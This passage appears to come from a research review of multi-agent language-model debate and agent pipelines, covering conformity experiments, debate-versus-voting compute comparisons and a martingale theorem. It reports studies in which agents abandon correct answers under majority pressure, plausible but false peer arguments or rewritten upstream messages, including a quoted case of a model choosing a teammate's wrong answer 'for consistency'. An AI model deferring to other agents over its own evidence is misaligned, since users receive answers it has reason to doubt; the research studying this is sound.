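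The same control is missing from a later study of logic puzzles, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Teams of models discussed the characters one at a time to work out each one's role. For puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct team answers rose from 17.33% before the debate to 69.33% after it, and for puzzles with eight, from 3.33% to 36.00%. But each agent gave a complete solution to a four-character puzzle six times, and a supervisor model settled any ties. Agents that attempted each puzzle six times alone might also have improved a great deal.

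Wu and colleagues also looked at agents that began in a majority with the wrong view of a character. Gemini-2.5-flash ended up right in 34.4% of these cases, gpt-5-mini in 30.0%, and the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in only 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. The researchers attribute the low figures to majority pressure, but a weak model that starts out wrong may stay wrong because it can't solve the puzzle.

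### Changes with and without peers

Hao and colleagues ran the missing control alongside the debate. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. The researchers had complete records for 1,040 of these disputed questions, which makes 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer:

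- In the no-peer control, the prompt contained the agent's own previous answer and a request to reconsider.
- In the answers-only condition, it also contained the four peers' answers.
- In the full condition, it contained the peers' answers and their reasoning.

The agents changed 37.0% of their answers with no peers in view, 46.9% after seeing the peers' answers, and 50.6% after seeing the reasoning too. Anyone who looked only at the debate would credit the peers with about half of all answers changing, when more than a third changed anyway. Hao and colleagues then sorted the pairs by what it took to change them:

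| What it took to change the answer | Pairs | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

For the last two rows, the new answer also had to be one a peer had given. Another 143 pairs changed in other ways, and 1,687 did not change in any condition.

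The 960 pairs in the second row are 29.3% of the 3,277 that did not change in the no-peer control. Among these 960, corrections outnumbered new errors by only 54, compared with 275 from reconsidering alone. Among the pairs that changed only after the agent saw the peers' reasoning, new errors outnumbered corrections by 20.

This sorting is rough because each agent went through the no-peer control only once. An agent that kept its answer in that run might have changed it in another, and its new answer would often match a peer's because the peers are copies of the same model. Some of the 960 changes may therefore be due to chance. Peers may also have influenced some of the 1,923 pairs that the table attributes to reconsidering.

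Models differ widely in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. On disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in this control condition, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw the peers' answers, so subtracting the control rate would put the peers' effect at −26 percentage points. The messages apparently made this model more consistent, but a simple difference in change rates can't distinguish that from the messages having less influence. Among pairs whose answer didn't change without peers, the share that adopted a peer's answer works out to about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% for Qwen3-Plus. Corrections and new errors were nearly equal in both models, with 40 corrections and 39 new errors for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 39 corrections and 37 new errors for Qwen3-Plus.

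The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If a control without peers used a milder instruction than the debate, the peers would therefore look more influential than they are.

### Following the count

To test the peers' influence more directly, Hao and colleagues made up the peers' answers. They chose 250 agents, each on a different question, that had started with a wrong answer and kept it on reconsidering. Each agent saw four sets of peer answers in separate calls, with everything else in the prompt unchanged:

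| Peers with the correct answer | Agents that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

This is a message intervention, and its effect is far too large to be chance. It also suggests that the agents responded more to how many peers gave an answer than to whether it was right. Few agents adopted the correct answer when only one of four peers gave it, though it was the same answer they saw when three did. These questions were hard for the agents, so following the majority may have been sensible. But it works badly when the majority is wrong, and half of the agents that were wrong and kept their answers when alone had no correct peer to learn from.

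Wrong agents were somewhat more likely to adopt a correct answer than correct agents were to adopt a wrong one. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose own answers had similar support among their peers, and found that 33.1% of the wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the correct answer, while 24.4% of the correct agents adopted a wrong one.

An answer can be influential even when nobody appears to have given it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. After a model answered correctly, they inserted six lines asserting the wrong answer it considered most likely. They varied only who seemed to be speaking:

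| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six assertions from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Asserting an option that did not exist changed only 15.2% of correct answers, so the models were not reacting to just any inserted text. In a smaller experiment on two of the models, a single line with no speaker changed 91.6% of correct answers, while six differently named speakers changed 62.7%, so the models were not counting independent votes. Hu and Qu read each answer from the model's token probabilities, which gave the models no chance to reason before answering. Models that can write out their reasoning may resist better.

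In a debate, this means an agent can adopt an answer simply because it is in the prompt. Such a change is real influence, but it is not evidence that the agent weighed its peers' responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna found high conformity even when agents in teams of ten saw only two of the others' responses.

### Answers, reasons and authors

Batra and colleagues compared the influence of a peer's answer with that of its reasoning. They ran debates among three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. They measured influence by the adoption margin, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the peer's answer and that of the recipient's previous answer.

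On Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' full messages raised this margin by 1.95, which multiplies the odds in favour of the peer's answer by about seven. The answers alone raised it by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31. Reasoning therefore accounted for

1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) = 69%

of the two separate effects. The figure for Gemma-4-E4B was 60%.

These shares seem to conflict with the GPT-4o results, in which the peers' answers changed about twice as many pairs as adding their reasoning later did. But Hao and colleagues did not test reasoning alone, so an agent that either the answers or the reasoning would have moved counts in their table as moved by the answers. In the other study, the reasoning often reveals the answer, so the 69% includes some influence of the answer itself.

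Reasoning need not be sound to have an effect. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues had one peer propose a wrong answer and varied the text that came with it:

| Text with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
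| A plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Each percentage is the share of 500 cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. All three models did so most often after reading the false argument. Generic text that only sounded like reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. These rates may not apply to ordinary debates, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The prompt also presented the correct option as the model's previous answer, although in 193 cases GPT-4o had first given the same wrong answer as the peer. The more elaborate texts were longer, which may explain some of their effect.

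Models are also influenced by who a text is said to come from. In the label-swapping test by Batra and colleagues, marking a text as the recipient's own multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. All three models also gave less weight to a professor described as having a poor track record than to a peer with no description.

Hao and colleagues tested a prompt meant to make agents copy each other less readily. They used it on the fifth of agent–question pairs in which the agent was most likely to adopt a peer's answer. The prompt told agents to change their first answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong. This reduced copying but didn't help the agents tell good answers from bad ones. New errors fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1. The estimated change in accuracy was −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5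 to +2.0.

### Choosing before reasoning

An agent that changes its answer in a debate usually writes an explanation first, which might suggest that it changed its mind while working through the problem. The early choices that Batra and colleagues recorded, before the models wrote any reasoning, often suggest otherwise. The table shows how often the early choice matched the final answer, among responses in which the model changed its answer:

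| Model | Already chosen, debate | Already chosen, no peers | Difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column includes only questions that produced changes both with and without peers, so a different mix of questions can't explain the gap.

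Without peers, models usually had to write some reasoning before they arrived at a new answer. In debate, they often chose a new answer on reading the messages, then wrote an explanation defending it. Their own reasoning therefore played a smaller part than it appears to in the transcript. The peers' reasoning still had more influence than their bare answers. Between a third and a half of the changes in debate did not match the choice the model had made before writing, and its written reasoning may have mattered in those cases.

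Batra and colleagues also traced the influence inside the models by blocking attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, to the peers' messages. An advantage over replacing the messages is that this leaves the prompt intact. Blocking attention removed the whole effect of the messages in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of Qwen's layers carry information forward in another way, which the block does not affect, so an experimenter who relied on this method would underestimate the peers' influence in such models.

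### Giving in without dropping the premise

An agent may state the majority's answer while its internal state still reflects the reasoning behind its old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested for this with questions that require an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain before answering Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

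As the model began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal state with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that the model is disposed to produce. They recorded how often the original middle step was among the top 100 candidates, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the result for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means no sign of the middle step, and 1 is the maximum. They later repeated the experiment with the model's own first answer hidden. The scores are for agents that gave in:

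| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In most of these conditions, agents that said the equivalent of "Rome" still showed signs of the middle step, "Spain". With their first answer hidden, they could not have copied that step from it, so they must have worked it out again from the question.

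Ni and Zou point out that a represented premise is not necessarily a belief. To test whether such a premise could still affect the answer, they pushed the model's internal state towards the original middle step. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated middle step. Pushing towards the original step had no effect in Llama and almost none in Gemma. The scores also depend heavily on the cut-off. Counting only the top 10 candidates lowers the score for visible answers to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other models.

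A low score does not show that the peers persuaded the agent, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models. The score therefore could not distinguish most of these agents, which were following an order, from agents that had abandoned their premise.

When the line of the transcript showing its own earlier answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B went from giving in least often of the four models to giving in most often. Like the effect of authorship labels, this suggests that an agent's resistance depends partly on seeing which answer was its own. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different rates of conformity if only one of them included the agent's earlier answer in the prompt.

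### Three agents, one vote

In the GPT-4o experiment, seeing peers' answers and reasoning raised individual accuracy on disputed questions from 42.2% in the no-peer control to 45.9%. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and the debate used 57% more tokens. Some improvements in individual answers cannot affect the vote, because an agent that switches from a wrong minority answer to the correct majority answer only adds to an existing majority.

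Batra and colleagues found that debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, by 1.2 percentage points for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. The gain of 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Unanimous errors, in which all three agents give the same wrong answer, were more common than in the no-peer control for all three models. They rose from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma.

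Agents that err together make a vote less informative, and Batra and colleagues express the loss as a number of effective independent voters. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, let σ² be the variance of one agent's score, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' scores. The average of the three scores then has variance

σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

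n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Three agents count as three voters if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0. They count as 1.5 voters if ρ is 0.5, and as one if ρ is 1, meaning they are always right or wrong together.

The researchers ran longer, twelve-round debates and applied the formula to questions on which the agents had at first disagreed. By the end, the three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. In the no-peer control, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. However, copies of one model share many errors even without communicating. Over all questions with a reference answer, including those on which the agents had agreed from the start, the agents were worth 1.27 to 1.62 voters after three rounds without peers and 1.07 after three rounds of debate.

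A group can have few effective voters without its answer being worse. If debate led all three agents to the right answer on nine questions in ten and to the same wrong answer on the tenth, they would count as one voter with 90% accuracy. But the group loses the ability to signal doubt by disagreeing. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the no-peer control.

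Most of this agreement came from one agent joining the other two. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds, 73% to 83% settled on the answer two agents had given at the start. This happened about as often in Qwen and Gemma groups that ended wrong as in those that ended right. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents gave that majority's answer after debate 76% of the time in both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in the no-peer control. Designers who want to use agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore record it before the agents read each other's answers.

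## Whether those changes improve the group's answer

In Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, corrections and new errors cancelled out exactly in the majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains why this might be the normal outcome. It proves that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change each agent's average chance of being right, however strongly the agents influence one another.

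### Beliefs that grow by counting

In their model, an agent holds a positive number α⁽ᵏ⁾ for each possible answer k. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. In each round the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from it, then picks an answer using those probabilities. Let S be the sum of the agent's numbers, and let answer 1 be correct. The agent's overall chance of giving the correct answer, which Choi and colleagues call its belief, is

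p = α⁽¹⁾ / S.

After reading a round of answers, the agent adds 1 to α⁽ᵏ⁾ for every agent that answered k, counting itself. If it reads N answers and c of them are correct, its new belief is

p′ = (α⁽¹⁾ + c) / (S + N).

The expected value of c is N times the average belief p̄ of the agents whose answers it reads. Since α⁽¹⁾ equals Sp,

E[p′] = (Sp + Np̄) / (S + N).

If p̄ equals p, the right-hand side is p. The expected belief after the next round then equals the current belief, so the sequence of beliefs is a martingale.

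The condition p̄ = p holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they start with the same numbers and add the same counts. It can fail when agents differ or read only some of the others. Under the formula, an agent's belief then moves towards the average belief of the agents it reads, which helps only if those agents are more accurate.

Suppose three identical agents choose between two answers, each with a belief of 0.6. The table gives their new belief after one exchange, depending on how many of them answered correctly. The rows differ in how firmly the agents hold their starting belief:

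| Starting numbers (right, wrong) | None right (6.4%) | One right (28.8%) | Two right (43.2%) | Three right (21.6%) | Expected belief | Next vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.650 | 0.900 | 0.6 | 62.6% |
| 3, 2 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.6 | 64.2% |
| 60, 40 | 0.583 | 0.592 | 0.602 | 0.612 | 0.6 | 64.8% |

For the middle row, the expected belief is

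0.064 × 0.375 + 0.288 × 0.5 + 0.432 × 0.625 + 0.216 × 0.75 = 0.6.

### A constant average can hide strong influence

In the first row, one round of messages can move an agent's belief from 0.6 to anywhere between 0.15 and 0.9. In the last row, messages have little effect. Average accuracy stays flat in both, so a flat accuracy curve isn't evidence that agents ignore their messages.

The theorem also concerns individual beliefs, not the vote. Before the exchange, a vote among these three agents is right 64.8% of the time. Afterwards, it is right slightly less often in the first two rows because agents that have added the same counts tend to be wrong together. Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence. The effect reverses if the agents start out wrong more often than right. With starting numbers of 2 and 3, the vote improves from 35.2% to 35.8%. Choi and colleagues conclude that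 voting accounts for essentially all of the improvement, but the theorem alone does not establish that.

Finally, the update rule gives every answer the same weight, regardless of how good the argument behind it is. Neutrality follows from that assumption, and most replies to the theorem change the assumption.

### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues tested teams of five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgments of helpfulness. These are the average scores:

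| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same on average. Llama's losses were spread across more benchmarks. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, two rounds of debate scored within one point of voting on every benchmark.

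Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how the scoring program extracts answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to GSM8K problems with the method from Du and colleagues' original debate study, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

The paper also reports that the average agent's accuracy stays roughly flat from round 1 to round 5, as the theorem predicts. This holds on most benchmarks, but the average Qwen agent's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The measurements may also miss an earlier drop. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the average agent in the debate scored 54.0% at round 1. If round 1 follows the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, most of the drop on arithmetic happened before the first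 measurement.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a rule for comparing the two methods fairly, based on how much computation each uses. An experimenter can credit debate with a gain only if it beats a method without communication that uses at least as much computation. To rule out a gain, the experimenter need only show that a method without communication does as well as debate with no more computation. Choi and colleagues' vote meets this second condition, since it uses only answers that the debaters already produce before reading each other's.

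Counting model calls understates the cost of debate, because agents also have to read. Suppose K agents take part in T rounds, including the first independent answers, and each reads the others' latest responses. The same number of tokens would pay for

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the response's share of the tokens in one prompt and response. For five agents and one exchange, k is 10 + 20r, or nearly 30 when the reasoning is much longer than the question.

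Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could sample several answers. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a similar comparison on 23 open-weight models. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% over four benchmarks, and a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. In an earlier version of the comparison, debate scored 1.8 points below voting because long transcripts overflowed some models' context windows.

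In their debates, however, corrections outnumbered new errors. In ten teams of mixed models, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and later rounds did not raise it further. Debate can therefore make agents' answers more accurate and still be no better than using the same effort to collect more votes.

### Giving confident answers more weight

Letting agents state their confidence and giving confident answers more weight can create a drift towards the truth, if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. In the example with starting numbers of 3 and 2, if a correct answer adds 1 to the count and a wrong one adds only 0.5, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.644 in one round.

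*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that weighting by confidence always increases belief in the correct answer on average. The proof treats the average of a ratio as a ratio of averages, which isn't generally valid. If correct agents are sometimes very confident and sometimes barely confident, expected belief in the correct answer can fall even though their average confidence is higher than that of incorrect agents. The mechanism is still sound when confidence consistently separates right answers from wrong ones.

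Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use other agents' reports. Averaged over eight test sets, the trained debaters beat a majority vote by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the debaters had extra training and produced 25 answers per question, compared with five for the vote. Debaters that had similar training without the confidence reward are a better comparison. When both groups started from a diverse set of answers, those trained with the reward scored 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

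During training, some agents stopped engaging with the others and simply gave an answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", so those phrases are useless as evidence of influence in the resulting transcripts.

### Mixing different models

Agents with different abilities break the condition p̄ = p, but that alone doesn't help the group. Suppose two agents have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, each with numbers that add up to 2. After one exchange, their expected beliefs are 0.7 and 0.5, so the average is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected average stays the same whenever all the agents read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly.

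The average rises if the stronger agent is harder to move. If that agent's numbers add up to 6 instead, its expected belief falls only to 0.75, while the weaker agent's still rises to 0.5, so the new average is 0.625. An inaccurate agent that is hard to move would lower the average.

In practice, mixing models has not been enough to make debate reliably beat the alternatives. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Using different models did make debate better at correcting errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But the vote also benefited from the mix. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that mixed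 teams only occasionally beat the best team built from a single model.

### Training models to judge arguments

Another reply concerns what an agent does with its peers' reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term to the update for the agent's own critique of the debate. Suppose the critique adds a total weight of m, of which b goes to the correct answer on average. With peer answers still counting as 1 each, expected belief changes by

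(b − mp) / (S + m + N).

The agent's expected belief in the correct answer rises if the critique puts a larger share of its weight on that answer than the agent currently does. In the running example, a critique with a total weight of 1, of which 0.9 is on the correct answer, raises expected belief from 0.6 to 0.633. The same critique has less effect in later rounds because S keeps growing, so the critique makes up a smaller share of it.

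To improve this critique, Liu and colleagues had a model solve a problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. In the more successful version, the two solutions gave the model's most common and second most common answers. They then had five copies of the model debate problems from four maths benchmarks, with one exchange. For Qwen3-8B-Base, debate lowered the vote's average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6% after ordinary training, but raised it from 56.7% to 61.6% after debate training.

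This is good evidence that training can make an exchange productive, because each comparison uses the same model before and after the exchange. It doesn't show that debate is the best use of the computation. The same debate-trained model averaged 65.0% without debate when Liu and colleagues took a vote over 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and four answers on the other. By the formula above, 32 answers use slightly more tokens than the debate, although many of the debate's tokens are input, which usually costs less to process.

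### When the right answer is in the minority

A vote cannot choose a correct answer that only one agent in five has given, but a debate can if the other agents recognise that it is right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the martingale result alongside an earlier theorem by Hu, Tan and colleagues, in which one correct answer can be enough to change the other agents' beliefs. In that theorem, agents treat each response as a clue to an underlying concept. A response that fits the true concept much better than any other shifts their beliefs towards the true concept, whatever the majority has answered. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents interpret messages.

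Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call the share of questions on which a correct answer is present but outvoted the recoverable headroom, H. They split debate's gain over the initial vote into three parts:

gain = HR + AI − VL.

V is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and A is the share on which no agent starts with the correct answer. R is the fraction of outvoted correct answers that debate recovers, I is the fraction of absent ones that it discovers, and L is the fraction of correct votes that it spoils. Suppose V is 70%, H is 12% and A is 18%. A debate that recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, discovers 5% of the absent ones and spoils 5% of the correct votes gains

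4.8 + 0.9 − 3.5 = 2.2 points.

A correct answer in the pool helps only if the agents can pick it out. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and started the debate from five chosen to be as different as possible. The share of questions with a correct answer among the five rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. But without the confidence training, final accuracy averaged only about 1 point higher than with a majority vote. Choosing for variety can also remove duplicates of the correct answer, leaving it with less support at the start.

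With Qwen3-4B, Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 independent answers. Both methods produced the same number of answers, but the study did not equalize the number of tokens they used. Most of the 3.2-point gain came from one test set of 60 questions on moral judgment, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven test sets was 0.8 points.

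They also tested whether agents respond to the quality of reasoning. They ran 50 debates for each combination of two models and two benchmarks, holding the candidate answers fixed and giving the recipient either correct or incorrect reasoning of equal length, with all stated answers removed. In every combination, recipients favoured the right answer more after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning. In a related test, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Both results show that content matters, but they would also occur if good and bad arguments swayed recipients equally. Evidence of a drift towards the truth would require correct reasoning to move recipients further from a neutral starting point than incorrect reasoning does.

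The fairest positive result comes from a system by Yoa and colleagues in which one leading agent answers first and consults a peer only if its token probabilities indicate uncertainty. On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, they ran this procedure five times per problem and took a vote. This scored 88.0% with about 5,400 tokens per problem, compared with 86.4% for a vote over seven ordinary answers with about 5,200. The difference is eight problems out of 500. They did not compare this system with one where the uncertain leader reconsiders alone, so the gain may come from a second attempt rather than from the peer's message.

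## Messages passed along agent pipelines

In a peer debate, every agent attempts the same question and can compare a peer's answer with its own. An agent in a pipeline often receives just one message and has to combine it with other information, such as documents, a database or tool output. An experimenter can test the message's effect on the recipient by hiding it, reversing its conclusion, masking one kind of content in it, or removing the sender. Removing the sender is the least precise of these tests, because it also removes everything else that agent would have done.

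### When the recipient has its own evidence

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff in which one agent drafts an answer with its reasoning and the recipient gives the final answer. The questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD questions require database queries, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA questions require facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. GPT-4o-mini was the main sender, and five models, including GPT-4o-mini, served as recipients.

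The researchers varied two things independently. The recipient either had the evidence it needed, such as the passages or the structure of the database, or did not. It also saw either the sender's message or a placeholder. For each evidence condition s, the value of the message is

τ(s) = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with it hidden.

The second quantity measures how much the evidence reduces that value:

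Γ = τ(without evidence) − τ(with evidence).

With GPT-4o-mini as the recipient, the scores (%) were:

| Benchmark | No evidence, message hidden | No evidence, message shown | Evidence, message hidden | Evidence, message shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| MuSiQue | 14.6 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 74.1 |
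| DROP | 14.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, the message raised the recipient's score by 34.3 points when the recipient had no evidence and lowered it by 5.7 points when it did, a difference (Γ) of 40.0 points. Γ was positive in all 25 combinations of recipient and benchmark, as expected, because any message helps less when the recipient can find the answer itself. A negative τ is more informative, because a recipient that could ignore bad messages should not do worse on average with messages than without them.

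With evidence, the average value of a message over the 25 combinations was −0.6 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3. Opposite effects again cancelled, as messages turned 202 wrong answers right and 274 right answers wrong on the four benchmarks other than DROP. The placeholder was "N/A", so these values may partly reflect an odd-looking prompt.

### Copying the sender's mistake

Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable if the recipient, given only the evidence, answered it correctly in at least two of three runs. Messages overrode 297 of 2,667 of these correct answers (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, even though the BIRD prompt included a warning that the draft might be wrong.

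The researchers checked 82 overrides, mostly on HotpotQA, and in 77 (94%) the recipient gave the sender's specific wrong answer. If the messages had merely confused the recipients, the new errors would have varied.

They then had another model rewrite each message to support a different conclusion, correcting wrong answers and corrupting right ones, while the recipient's evidence stayed the same:

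| Benchmark | Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA | Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| MuSiQue | Right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |
| MuSiQue | Wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |

When the sender was right on HotpotQA, reversing its message cost 39.0 points, which the score with no message splits into two parts:

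−39.0 = −5.2 − 33.8.

Only 5.2 points came from losing a helpful message, and the other 33.8 came from receiving a misleading one.

A smaller edit changed only the final answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. On MuSiQue, this made GPT-4o-mini abandon 12 of 48 correct answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 abandon 13 of 51, but Kimi K2.6 only 3 of 49. On BIRD, the three recipients together abandoned one of 113. So for some models and tasks, changing the conclusion alone can mislead the recipient, even when the reasoning above it still points to the right answer.

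Asking recipients to reason step by step did not reliably prevent overrides. One question was which of two film directors was from the US. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut, and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then chose Wang too, "for consistency".

A wrong message can still help. As the sender, Kimi K2.6 got 87 MuSiQue questions wrong, yet its messages raised the recipient's score on those questions by 10.5 points. The score fell by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the recipient could solve alone and rose by 19.1 on the other 69. In most cases where the message helped, the recipient picked the right answer out of Kimi's reasoning.

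### Testing other explanations

Gong and colleagues tested four possible explanations. The recipients might have been deferring to a teammate, favouring whatever they read first, or changing their answers because they had a second attempt. The message might also have changed only the format of their answers, which an automatic scorer could mark as an error.

The test of source labels used 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could solve and the sender had got wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered 17 of them incorrectly when the prompt attributed the message to a teammate, 16 when it named an unverified tool, and 18 when it gave no source. With no message, it got one wrong. It still got 16 wrong when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, most pairs of labels passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

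The order in which recipients saw the message and the evidence did not explain the overrides either. Recipients that answered from the evidence before they saw the message still switched to the sender's wrong answer.

To separate the effect of the message from that of a second attempt, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini review its answers to 400 HotpotQA questions with the same two-step prompt, once with the message and once with a placeholder. Where the sender was wrong, 34 answers were right only without the message and 5 were right only with it, so reconsidering alone cannot account for the damage. Scoring yes-or-no answers more leniently reduced the override rate but did not eliminate it.

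These experiments gave recipients complete, accurate evidence and asked questions with short, checkable answers. Recipients with less complete evidence might start with fewer correct answers that a message could change, and they might have more reason to trust the sender.

### When removing messages pays

Since wrong messages do harm, a designer might have a detector flag suspicious messages and withhold them from the recipient. But the detector will also flag some correct messages, and withholding those costs accuracy. Let g be the gain from removing a wrong message, l the loss from removing a right one, and p the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Removal breaks even when pg = (1 − p)l, or

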